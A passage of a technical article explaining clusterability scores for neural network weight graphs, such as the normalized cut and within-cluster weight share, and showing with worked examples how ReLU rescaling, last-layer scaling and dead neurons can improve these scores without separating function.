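# How neural networks can score well on weight-graph clusterability without separating function

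## What a clusterability score measures and what it leaves out

Clusterability is the degree to which a neural network's weights divide its neurons into groups, with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. Researchers measure it with a score, and some add the score to the training objective so that the network forms such groups while it learns its task.

They do this because a trained network is hard to divide into parts that can be understood separately. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, describes how a network could be read as a multi-step computer program, which seems to require that its parts work independently enough for a person to understand one without the rest. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, train networks to split into disjoint clusters so that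 they can study each cluster in isolation. If everything a network had learned about some subject sat in one cluster, a developer could also delete that cluster and keep the rest. Golechha and colleagues mention that gradient routing, which assigns tasks to parts of a network in advance, offers this kind of selective removal.

Both uses depend on what the clusters do when the network runs, but the score depends only on the weights. During training, gradient descent adjusts the weights in whatever way improves the score, whether or not the clusters work more independently as a result.

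### From a network to a graph

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights between two adjacent layers form a weight matrix, with one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each layer. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a network of such layers, each fully connected to the next.

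*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents an MLP as a weight graph. Each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, is a node, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has weight $A_{ij}$, the absolute value of the network weight between them. In convolutional networks, the nodes are channels, and the edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights linking them. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), presented its measure as a notion of modularity. The 2021 version uses the narrower word "clusterability" in its title and treats it as a graph-theoretic analog of modularity.

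Four quantities follow from the graph. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$. The cut weight of a cluster $X$ is the total weight of the edges that join a neuron in $X$ to a neuron outside it. The volume of $X$ is the sum of the degrees of its neurons, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end, and an edge that leaves it counts once. The normalized cut, or n-cut, of a division into $k$ clusters is then

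$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\ldots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{cut}(X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

A lower score means the network is more clusterable. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the score, because the constant multiplies both the cut weight and the volume.

The n-cut is easier to interpret as a probability. Suppose we pick one of the $k$ clusters, each with equal chance, and then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons, with probability proportional to the edge's weight. Filan and colleagues show that the probability of picking an edge that leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by $k$. A small cluster counts as much as a large one because each is equally likely to be picked.

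The same reading gives a baseline for the n-cut. Suppose that every weight has the same size and that each of the $k$ clusters takes an equal share of every layer. A neuron then sends $1/k$ of its edge weight to its own cluster and $(k-1)/k$ elsewhere, so each cluster contributes $(k-1)/k$ to the sum and the n-cut is $k-1$. Filan and colleagues mostly use 12 clusters, which gives a baseline of 11. They measured n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 for untrained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. These networks can score below 11 without any learned structure because random weights are uneven and the clustering algorithm looks for a division that exploits the unevenness. The algorithm can also choose clusters that take unequal shares of each layer.

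The table converts some of their averages into the share of edge weight that leaves a typical cluster. Pruning here means deleting weights until 90% are zero, and dropout means switching off random neurons during training.

| Network (k = 12) | n-cut | n-cut divided by k |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights, balanced clusters | 11 | 0.92 |
| Untrained MLP | 10.2–10.4 | 0.85–0.87 |
| MLP trained on handwritten digits | 10.02 | 0.84 |
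| The same, with pruning | 8.88 | 0.74 |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 0.70 |

So even the last of these networks, which is clearly more clusterable than an untrained one, has clusters that send about 70% of their edge weight outside. "More clusterable" only describes how a network compares with another, and none of these networks is close to having separate parts.

Comparisons across architectures are also risky. Filan and colleagues found n-cuts of 10.90 to 10.95 for small untrained convolutional networks and 8.45 to 8.63 for an untrained VGG, a deeper convolutional design. The untrained VGG scores about the same as a trained and pruned MLP. Filan and colleagues compare each network with copies whose weights they have shuffled, to test whether its score reflects more than its layout and its spread of weight sizes.

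### Two objectives for training

Gradient descent can't optimize the n-cut directly. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The usual approximation, spectral clustering, ends by assigning each neuron to a single cluster, and these assignments change abruptly as the weights change, so they provide no useful gradient. The two objectives below get around this in different ways.

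Filan and colleagues penalize eigenvalues. They take the matrix of edge weights $A$ and the diagonal matrix of degrees $D$, and form the normalized graph Laplacian

$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A).$$

Its eigenvalues, in increasing order, are $0 = \lambda_1 \le \lambda_2 \le \ldots \le \lambda_N$. In their experiment they penalized the second, third and fourth, with weight 0.1. Written as a sum, the objective is

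$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.1\,(\lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \lambda_4).$$

A low $k$-th eigenvalue means that the graph divides easily into $k$ parts, and the reason is visible if one gives each neuron $i$ a number $f_i$ and computes

$$R(f) = \frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i f_i^2}.$$

Only edges whose endpoints have different values of $f$ add to the numerator of $R$. If $f$ is 1 on one cluster and 0 everywhere else, the numerator is the cluster's cut weight and the denominator is its volume, so $R$ is exactly that cluster's term in the n-cut. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the smallest upper bound on $R$ that some $k$ linearly independent assignments and all their linear combinations can satisfy. If the graph consists of $k$ disconnected pieces, the $k$ assignments that mark the pieces all have $R = 0$, and $\lambda_k$ is zero. If $\lambda_k$ is small but not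 zero, there are $k$ assignments that vary little across heavy edges, and one can round them into $k$ groups with few heavy edges between them. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan proved this in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* (2011). For any $k$ disjoint groups, consider the largest ratio of cut weight to volume among them, and let $\rho(k)$ be the smallest value of that ratio over all choices of groups. Then $\lambda_k/2 \le \rho(k) \le c\,k^2\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ for some constant $c$.

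The bound on the right is loose. *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) points out that for large $k$ the factor $k^2$ can make it trivial. Filan and colleagues trained ten small MLPs with the penalty and ten without, each with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, on digit images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. In practice the penalty did lower the average n-cut for 12 clusters, from 10.02 to 8.93 before pruning and from 7.11 to 5.51 after it. They report little loss of accuracy. That is fair for the unpruned networks, whose test accuracy went from 95.7% to 95.9%, but the accuracy of the pruned networks fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. They renormalized the weights after every step because rescaling alone could otherwise have lowered the eigenvalues.

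Golechha and colleagues avoid the clustering step altogether. They fix the clusters before training, as contiguous blocks of equal size, and reward the network for moving its weight into the blocks. For a weight matrix $W$ the within-cluster share is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\;\mathbb{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Higher means more clusterable. With $k$ equal clusters and no structure, $C$ is about $1/k$. The training objective, with $\beta$ as the strength of the reward and a sum over the matrices $u$ to be clustered, is

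$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta \sum_u C_u.$$

(Golechha and colleagues print the second term with a minus sign in one equation and a plus sign in another. Since the aim is a higher $C$, the minus sign is the right one when the term is $C$ itself.)

This objective takes little compute and raises $C$ very effectively. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two epochs of fine-tuning with four clusters raised $C$ from 0.24, slightly below the random value of 0.25, to 0.97. Golechha and colleagues also tried starting from clusters found by a spectral algorithm, but the small initial advantage disappeared during training, so they used arbitrary blocks. A high $C$ is therefore not evidence that training has uncovered a division that already existed.

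The squares in the formula also affect how to read a figure like 0.97, because large crossing weights lower the score a lot and small ones barely lower it. Suppose, for simplicity, that all weights inside the clusters have one size and all crossing weights another. With four equal clusters there are three crossing entries for every inside one, so $C = 0.966$ (the Pythia value before rounding) implies crossing weights about 11% as large as the inside ones. The crossing weights then add up to about a third of the inside total, so by absolute weight, which is what the n-cut counts, roughly a quarter of the total still crosses between clusters. Many small weights can together carry a good deal of signal between clusters, so reading 0.97 as "97% separate" is too optimistic.

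### Functional separation

People who train for clusterability want functional separation, meaning that what one cluster computes depends little on what the others compute. A degenerate solution is a network that scores well on clusterability without a matching gain in functional separation. A network can fit this definition without anyone having intended to cheat. It may perform its task accurately and still be of no use to someone who wants to study or remove one cluster at a time.

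Functional separation is easily confused with specialization. A cluster is specialized if it matters more for some tasks or inputs than for others, but a specialized cluster may still need the output of every other cluster. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), ordinary dense training with an incentive for modules to compete produced specialized modules that relied on one another, whereas sparse training produced modules that could be deployed individually.

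There is direct evidence that the structure of a network's connections is a weak guide to function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), Béna and Goodman varied how sparsely sub-networks connect to each other and measured how specialized the sub-networks became. Specialization rose steadily as these connections grew sparser, but a network with moderately high structural modularity could still show almost no functional modularity. Only extreme sparsity ensured functional modularity. They draw the same lesson for neuroscience, where researchers hope to infer function from wiring diagrams. If the lesson carries over to weight graphs, the score is least informative about function in the middle of the scale, where most of the n-cuts above lie.

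### What the graph does not contain

Filan and colleagues state that their definition uses only the learned weights, not the data or the activations (the values neurons take when the network runs). The graph also omits the signs of the weights, because its edges use absolute values, and it excludes biases.

The graph omits the signs of the weights, so it cannot show cancellation. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and a third subtracts one from the other, the third is always zero. The graph still has two strong paths from x to that neuron, which exaggerates its dependence on x. A control designed only to detect scores that are too good would miss this error.

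A ReLU neuron's bias sets where it begins to respond. With a large enough negative bias, the neuron outputs zero on every input it receives, but its edges keep their full weight. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that the nonlinearity and the bias are likely essential for modules to emerge in its networks. Yet, like other graph methods, it counts modules from gaps between Laplacian eigenvalues, which it computes from normalized absolute weights alone.

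The missing activations matter because one neuron's influence on another depends on the weight between them multiplied by how much the first neuron's activation varies. A crossing weight of 0.01 on a neuron whose activation varies by 500 changes the receiving neuron's total by 5. A weight of 5 on a neuron whose activation varies by 0.1 changes it by only 0.5, even though the graph gives that edge 500 times the weight of the first. How much a neuron varies depends on the data, so the same weights can be functionally separate on one set of inputs and entangled on another.

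### A network with a good score and shared function

A network small enough to check by hand shows the gap between score and function. It is a constructed illustration, which nobody trained. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_1 = h_1, \quad y_2 = h_2.$$

Put $x_1$, $h_1$ and $y_1$ in one cluster and $x_2$, $h_2$ and $y_2$ in the other. All six edges have weight 1, since the graph drops the minus sign. Each input has degree 2, each hidden neuron has degree 3 and each output has degree 1, so each cluster has volume 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Two edges cross, from $x_1$ to $h_2$ and from $x_2$ to $h_1$, and both touch both clusters, so each cluster has cut weight 2. The n-cut is

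$$\frac{2}{6} + \frac{2}{6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The baseline for two clusters is 1, and no other division of this graph into two clusters does better than 2/3. Under the probability interpretation, a third of a cluster's edge weight leads out of it, far less than in any network in the table above.

Each output nevertheless depends on both inputs, and $y_1$ depends on them equally. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the outputs are 2 and 0. Setting $x_2$ to zero, as someone might do to study the first cluster alone, changes them to 1 and 1. Removing the second cluster along with $x_2$ would change what the first cluster computes on every input where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is not zero, and on some others.

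The score looks good because of the last layer. Without $y_1$ and $y_2$, and with the hidden neurons as the outputs, four edges remain, each cluster has volume 4 and cut weight 2, and the n-cut is exactly 1, the value for a graph with no clusters. The two output neurons only copy a number, but their edges lie inside the clusters and add to the volume. The copying layer has the same effect on the eigenvalue objective, lowering $\lambda_2$ from 1 to about 0.42. The within-cluster share $C$ depends on the matrix. It is 1/2 for the first, which is the random value for two clusters, and 1 for the second. Averaging the two would give 3/4, with all of the gain coming from the copying layer.

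If instead $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, no edge crosses between clusters, the n-cut is 0, and each output depends only on its own input. Complete disconnection guarantees functional separation when the graph includes every path by which one cluster can affect another. If any edges still connect the clusters, the score can improve while the dependence between them stays the same.

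A network can score well without separating function in four known or derivable ways. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can shrink its weights between clusters and enlarge its other weights to compensate, without changing the function the network computes. Dead neurons, and small groups with almost no connection to the rest, can be counted as well-separated clusters. One cluster can contain nearly all the neurons or do nearly all the computation, which leaves little to cross between clusters. Clusters can also affect one another through parts of the network that the graph or the penalty leaves out, such as normalization layers and unpenalized weight matrices.

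## Rescaling the weights of ReLU neurons

Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the network's function unchanged because ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z) for every positive number a. Take a hidden neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and an outgoing weight $u$, and let $c$ be any positive number. Then

$$(cu)\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x+b}{c}\right) = u\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b).$$

Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and multiplying all its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's output the same on every input, a property called the rescaling symmetry. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) points out that this symmetry applies to each neuron individually, so it holds in any feed-forward network, layered or not. Each hidden neuron has its own $c$, so a network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 1,000 scaling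 factors that can change without affecting its output.

### Lowering the n-cut

The two-input network from the previous section, in which each output copies one hidden neuron, shows how much this is worth. Divide the incoming weights of both hidden neurons by $c$ and multiply their outgoing weights by $c$. The four edges between inputs and hidden neurons now have weight $1/c$, and the two edges to the outputs have weight $c$. Each cluster has cut weight $2/c$. Its volume is $2/c$ from the input, $2/c + c$ from the hidden neuron and $c$ from the output, which makes $4/c + 2c$. The n-cut is

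$$2\cdot\frac{2/c}{4/c+2c} = \frac{2}{2+c^2}.$$

Filan and colleagues penalize the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the Laplacian. The second equals $1 - c/\sqrt{2+c^2}$, so it also falls, while the third and fourth stay at 1.

| c | n-cut | Second eigenvalue | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.42 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.18 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.10 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 0.0196 | 0.01 | 200 |

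At $c = 10$, only about 1% of a cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster, yet $y_1$ still depends equally on both inputs. The score improves because the copying edges now hold nearly all the volume. These numbers were calculated for a constructed network, not measured in a training run. Training is likely to rescale the weights in the same way, though, because the task loss does not depend on $c$, so even a weak penalty on the eigenvalues can change $c$ without increasing the task loss.

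### Raising the within-cluster share

Golechha and colleagues compute the within-cluster share $C$ separately for each weight matrix, which gives some protection against rescaling. In the example, rescaling multiplies every entry of the first matrix by $1/c$. This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of $C$, so $C$ stays at 1/2 for the first matrix and 1 for the second. Computing a single fraction over both matrices would remove the protection, because that fraction rises from 0.67 at $c = 1$ to 0.9999 at $c = 10$.

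Even with separate matrices, rescaling can change $C$ unless all the neurons in a layer have the same $c$. For example, a hidden layer might have two neurons, A and B, in different clusters. Neuron A receives all its input from its own cluster but sends half of its squared outgoing weight to the other. Neuron B receives half of its squared incoming weight from the other cluster but sends all its output to its own. Each neuron's squared incoming weights sum to 1, as do its squared outgoing weights. Multiplying A's incoming weights by 3, dividing B's by 3, and adjusting the outgoing weights to keep the function the same changes the squared weights by a factor of 9.

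| Squared weight | Incoming, inside | Incoming, crossing | Outgoing, inside | Outgoing, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B before | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| A after | 9 | 0 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| B after | 1/18 | 1/18 | 9 | 0 |

Before the change, $C$ is 1.5/2 = 0.75 in both matrices. Afterwards it is

$$\frac{9 + 1/18}{9 + 1/9} \approx 0.994$$

in both. Neuron A dominates the first matrix, where its weights are clean, and B dominates the second. With a general factor $s$ in place of 3, $C$ is $1 - 1/(2(s^4+1))$, so a factor of 2 is already enough for 0.97.

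The incentive to rescale can be very large. Golechha and colleagues report results for a reward strength of 40 and found them stable across other values. At that strength, raising $C$ from 0.75 to 0.994 in each of two matrices lowers the training objective by about 19.5, whereas a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. None of the four steps in their training procedure normalizes the weights. Rescaling could therefore have contributed to their high scores, but gradient descent can also raise $C$ by removing crossing weights. Recomputing $C$ after giving every neuron the same incoming norm would show how much of the gain in their ReLU networks doesn't come from rescaling.

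### Normalizing after every step

Filan and colleagues anticipated this problem in an appendix, where they write that regularizing for clusterability "will induce these transformations" because cutting weights close to zero does little to worsen the clustering score. They add that the result is no more modular in any real sense. They base this argument on the form of the score. Their experiment compares networks with and without the penalty, but they normalized the weights whenever they applied it, so the experiment doesn't measure how far rescaling would have gone without normalization.

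Their control uses the symmetry itself to undo any rescaling. After each gradient step, it goes through the hidden layers from input to output and does the following for each neuron:

1. Join the incoming weights and the bias into one vector and compute its length $x$.
2. If $x$ is not zero, multiply the incoming weights and the bias by $\sqrt2/x$, which gives the vector length $\sqrt2$.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by $x/\sqrt2$.

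The function stays the same throughout. One pass is enough, because normalizing a layer changes the weights that enter it and the weights that leave it, but never the weights that enter an earlier layer. Filan and colleagues chose $\sqrt2$ to keep the benefits of He initialization, a common way of drawing starting weights, under which the squared incoming weights of a ReLU neuron add up to 2 on average. (Including the bias in the length has side effects of its own, which belong with the other parts that the graph omits.)

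In the two-input network, each hidden neuron's incoming weights have size $1/c$ and form a vector of length $\sqrt2/c$. The algorithm multiplies them by $c$ and divides the outgoing weights by $c$. Every weight returns to size 1 and the n-cut returns to 0.667, whatever $c$ was. For neurons A and B, the algorithm sets the squared incoming weight of each to 2 and the squared outgoing weight of each to 1/2. Half of one neuron's weight then crosses in each matrix, so $C$ is 0.75 again.

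The normalization also makes $C$ more meaningful for the second matrix. Once all incoming norms are equal, the norm of a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to the product of its original incoming and outgoing norms. Rescaling can't change that product, so a neuron counts for more in $C$ only if its weights can pass on a stronger signal.

Most optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, which still reflect the old scales after a reset. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) studied a related procedure that periodically rebalances pairs of transformer matrices. With Lion, an optimizer that uses only the signs of its updates, full rebalancing made results less consistent across random seeds, and rescaling the stored averages along with the weights removed most of that variation. Filan and colleagues used Adam, which also stores averages, but they normalized after every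 step, so each correction was probably small. Another option is to compute the penalty on a normalized copy of the weights, without rescaling the weights themselves. The gradient then has no component along the rescaling direction, so no reset is needed.

### The scale of the last layer

The algorithm normalizes only hidden neurons. Output neurons have no outgoing weights to compensate for rescaling, so the algorithm can't change the scale of the last matrix without changing the outputs. It also doesn't limit the outgoing weights of neurons that never fire.

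Multiplying the last weight matrix by a positive number changes a classifier's outputs but not its predictions, because the largest output stays the largest. In the two-input network, multiplying the last layer by 10 while keeping the hidden neurons normalized leaves each cluster's cut weight at 2 but raises its volume from 6 to 24. The n-cut drops from 0.667 to 0.167 without changing any prediction.

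Unlike hidden rescaling, scaling up the last layer changes the task loss, and may lower it at first, because cross-entropy falls as the network becomes more confident in correct answers. Suppose a two-class network gets 95% of its examples right and 5% wrong, always with a gap of 1 between the two outputs. Its loss is lowest when the outputs are about 2.9 times as large. Beyond that, further scaling adds more loss on the wrong answers than it removes on the right ones. If the two-input network had the same accuracy and output gap, minimising the task loss alone through this scaling would lower its n-cut from 0.667 to about 0.40. If a network classifies all its training examples correctly, larger outputs always lower the task loss, so both terms of the objective push the last layer to grow.

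Scaling up the last layer improves the score only if that layer divides more cleanly than the rest. As one matrix grows, it makes up more of the total edge weight, and the n-cut of the whole network approaches the n-cut of that matrix. The last layer of the two-input network divides perfectly, so the network's n-cut approaches zero as that layer grows. A last layer with many crossing weights would make the score worse as it grew. One can remove the effect by dividing the last matrix by its norm when computing the score, while leaving the weights the network uses unchanged.

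### Weight decay and the conserved quantity

Weight decay, or an L2 penalty on the weights, discourages extreme rescaling. Let a neuron's incoming weights have norm $p$ and its outgoing weights norm $q$. Rescaling leaves the function unchanged but changes the two squared norms to $p^2/c^2$ and $c^2q^2$, so the penalty is lowest when they are equal. In the two-input network, this happens at $c \approx 1.19$, where the n-cut is 0.586. At $c = 10$, the sum of the network's squared weights is 200 instead of 6.

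How well weight decay protects against this rescaling depends on the coefficients. Filan and colleagues used an L2 coefficient of $5\times10^{-5}$ in other experiments. With that value and their eigenvalue penalty of 0.1, the combined penalty on the two-input network is lowest at $c \approx 5.5$, where the n-cut is about 0.06. Weight decay therefore stops the rescaling only after the n-cut has ceased to be meaningful. The balance would be different in a large network, where the L2 penalty adds up over many more weights but there are still only three eigenvalues. Weight decay is even less effective for neurons A and B. The threefold rescaling raises their total squared weight from 4 to 18.2, and the L2 coefficient would have to be about 1.4 to cancel the gain of 19.5 in the objective.

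A conservation law explains where the drift comes from. Suppose the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Rescaling then leaves the loss constant, so its derivative in that direction is zero. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, this means that for each hidden neuron

$$\sum_{\text{in}} w\,g - \sum_{\text{out}} w\,g = 0.$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each weight changes at the rate $-g$. The difference between the squared norms then changes at the rate

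$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\sum_{\text{in}} w^2 - \sum_{\text{out}} w^2\right) = -2\left(\sum_{\text{in}} w\,g - \sum_{\text{out}} w\,g\right) = 0.$$

Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues prove this for general feed-forward ReLU networks, treating each bias as an incoming weight from an extra input fixed at 1. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino trace the result to work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks.

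For each hidden neuron in the two-input network, the conserved difference is 2 − 1 = 1 at $c = 1$ and about −100 at $c = 10$. Training on the task alone, with very small steps, could never move a neuron from one value to the other. Training with a clusterability penalty can, because the conservation law doesn't apply to a penalty that depends on the weights directly and not only through the outputs. This suggests a diagnostic that takes little compute, which is to record the difference for every neuron during training and compare it with a run without the penalty. The comparison run is necessary because steps of finite size also break the conservation, as Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino note.

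Under gradient flow, weight decay favours balance because of how the task gradient responds to it. Kim points out that the decay step in AdamW, a standard optimizer for transformers, shrinks both matrices of a pair by the same factor and so leaves the ratio of their norms unchanged. But if a neuron has squared norms of 16 and 1 and decay halves them to 8 and 0.5, the task gradient then has to restore their product, and by the conservation law it adds the same amount to each. They end up at about 9.2 and 1.7, so the ratio falls from 16 to about 5. Adam and AdamW rescale the gradient for each weight separately, so nothing guarantees that the additions are equal. Kim reports that in Pythia 410M, the norms of the query and key matrices, which can be rescaled against each other in the same way, drifted apart by a factor of up to about 6 in the deep layers during ordinary pre-training. It would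 therefore be unwise to rely on weight decay as the only control.

### Scores that do not depend on scale

An alternative to correcting the weights is to measure something that rescaling doesn't change. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) uses the products of the weights along each path through a network. Rescaling a neuron on the path divides one factor by $c$ and multiplies the next by $c$, so the product stays the same. The paper uses this invariance to choose better-conditioned starting weights, and on one image dataset its method reached the baseline's accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs. It does not apply the method to clusterability, but one could add up the absolute products for all paths from input to output and use the share from paths that stay within one cluster as a clusterability score.

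The two-input network has four paths, each with a weight product of 1, and two of them cross between clusters. The within-cluster share is therefore 1/2 for every $c$. It stays at 1/2 when the last layer grows by a factor of 10, because this multiplies all four products by 10. For neurons A and B, the squared version of the share is 1/2 both before and after rescaling. This is lower than the 0.75 in each matrix because a path leaves its cluster if either of its two weights crosses.

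Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of paths in ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, at around $10^{53}$, which is too many to list. In a plain MLP, matrix multiplication gives the sums without listing paths. The first sum is found by replacing each weight with its absolute value, multiplying the matrices together and adding up the entries of the result. The second is found the same way, but with all crossing weights set to zero. The share is the second sum divided by the first. Its drawback is that it depends on depth, so only networks of the same depth are comparable. With $k$ equal clusters, $m$ matrices and uniform weights, the share is $1/k^m$, which would be 1/4 for the two-input network. Path products also don't show which neurons are active on real inputs.

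Another approach is to score one standard set of weights chosen from all those that compute the same function. *Equi-normalization* is one way to choose it. The algorithm in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) goes through the layers and rescales each hidden neuron's weights so that the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Balancing one layer unbalances the neighbouring layers, so the algorithm repeats the process. If every hidden neuron has at least one incoming and one outgoing connection, it converges to the rescaled weights with the smallest overall norm. With the Euclidean norm, these are also the rescaled weights with the smallest L2 penalty.

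Kim's method, SAGGS, balances more coarsely by giving the two matrices in a pair equal overall norms. The table shows the results of applying the controls to the three constructed examples.

| Control | n-cut, hidden weights rescaled by 10 | n-cut, last layer multiplied by 10 | C, neurons A and B rescaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0196 | 0.167 | 0.994 |
| Incoming norm fixed at √2 (Filan and colleagues) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
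| Equal norms for each pair of matrices (Kim) | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.994 |
| Equal norms for each neuron (*Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*) | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.75 |

Balancing each neuron is the only one of these that handles all three. It removes the effect of the last layer's factor of 10 by spreading that factor evenly over all the matrices, since multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't affect the n-cut. SAGGS fails on neurons A and B because the rescaling leaves the two matrices with equal norms, so SAGGS doesn't change them. Kim designed SAGGS to stabilize training, and this failure may not matter for that purpose.

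The first column also shows that the same function has an n-cut of 0.667 under one normalization and 0.586 under another. Balancing sums of absolute weights instead of Euclidean norms would give 0.5. Normalized n-cuts are therefore comparable only if they use the same normalization.

Rebalancing seems to have little downside. In one experiment, Kim artificially rescaled a 123.8-million-parameter transformer partway through training, with factors that rose to about 100 in the deepest layer. The validation loss immediately changed by less than 0.0001, but after further training the rescaled model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 24.62, against 20.84 for the untouched control. With rebalancing every 50 steps, the rescaled model reached 20.85. So although rescaling preserves the network's function, it harms later training because it changes how far each weight moves relative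 to its size. A clusterability penalty that encourages rescaling could therefore worsen a network's later training as well as make its score less reliable.

### Which parts of a transformer have the symmetry

Many transformers no longer use plain ReLU layers. A common replacement is the gated MLP. Two matrices read the same input, one of them passes through a smooth nonlinear function, and the layer multiplies the two results entry by entry before a third matrix produces the output. The version called SwiGLU computes

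$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big],$$

where SiLU(z) is z times the logistic function of z and ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The branch through $W_{\text{up}}$ is linear, so one can multiply a channel's weights in $W_{\text{up}}$ by any positive number and divide its weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ by the same number. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that this is exact as long as any bias on the linear branch scales with it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the same result for any nonzero factor, including negative ones, and for gates with other nonlinear functions.

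The gate matrix can't be rescaled this way, because SiLU(cz) is not c SiLU(z). *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) observes that a SwiGLU layer still has as many free rescalings as a ReLU layer of the same width, one per channel, but that they act on a different pair of matrices, $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$. The example of neurons A and B therefore applies unchanged if $C$ covers those two matrices. A normalization for these layers should act on each channel of $W_{\text{up}}$ and leave the gate matrix unchanged.

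GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, lacks ReLU's exact rescaling symmetry when it stands alone in an MLP, so Kim leaves such layers out of SAGGS. Lebeurrier and colleagues found that their own rescaling approximately preserved the function with GELU and SiLU. The approximation is better when the incoming weights are scaled up than when they are scaled down. GELU(z) equals $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying the incoming weights by $s$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $s$ changes the function to $z\,\Phi(sz)$. For large $s$, this is nearly ReLU(z) and never differs from the original by more than 0.17. For small $s$, it approaches $z/2$, and the neuron becomes almost linear. With $s = 1/10$, an input of 3 gives 1.85, where the original gave almost 3.

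GELU therefore prevents the rescaling in the two-input network, which needs smaller incoming weights, but does much less to stop rescaling from raising $C$. Multiplying A's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3, while leaving B as it is, raises $C$ from 0.75 to 0.95 in both matrices. A's activation, measured on its original scale, changes by at most 0.17, which further training could probably make up for. This matters for the language models that Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned, because GPT-2 and Pythia both use GELU.

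Attention layers allow the most freedom. In each attention head, a value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from the input and an output matrix $W_O$ writes it back. Both steps are linear, so one can scale $W_V$ up and $W_O$ down by any factor. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes a much larger symmetry. For any invertible matrix $G$, the head computes the same function after replacing

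$$W_V \to W_V G^{-1}, \qquad W_O \to G\,W_O.$$

$W_V$ has a row for each input dimension and a column for each of the head's internal dimensions. If the head has 64 internal dimensions, $G$ can be any invertible block of 64 rows of $W_V$. The transformation turns this block into the identity matrix, so within it each internal dimension reads from exactly one of the 64 inputs. If each internal dimension is put in the same cluster as its input, the block's within-cluster share is 1, although the head still computes the same function.

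Fixing the norm of each internal dimension doesn't undo this change, because $G$ mixes the dimensions as well as stretching them. The product $W_V W_O$ is the same for every $G$, so changing $G$ can't improve a score computed on the product. Such a score measures how much the head carries from one cluster of the model's main dimensions to another, but it doesn't assign the head's internal dimensions to clusters.

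## Dead neurons and small disconnected groups

The n-cut for $k$ clusters and the $k$-th eigenvalue are both 0 when the graph consists of $k$ disconnected pieces, however small some of them are. A network can therefore get the best possible score if it splits into $k$ equal parts, or if $k-1$ tiny groups are disconnected and the rest is unchanged.

### The price of an isolated group

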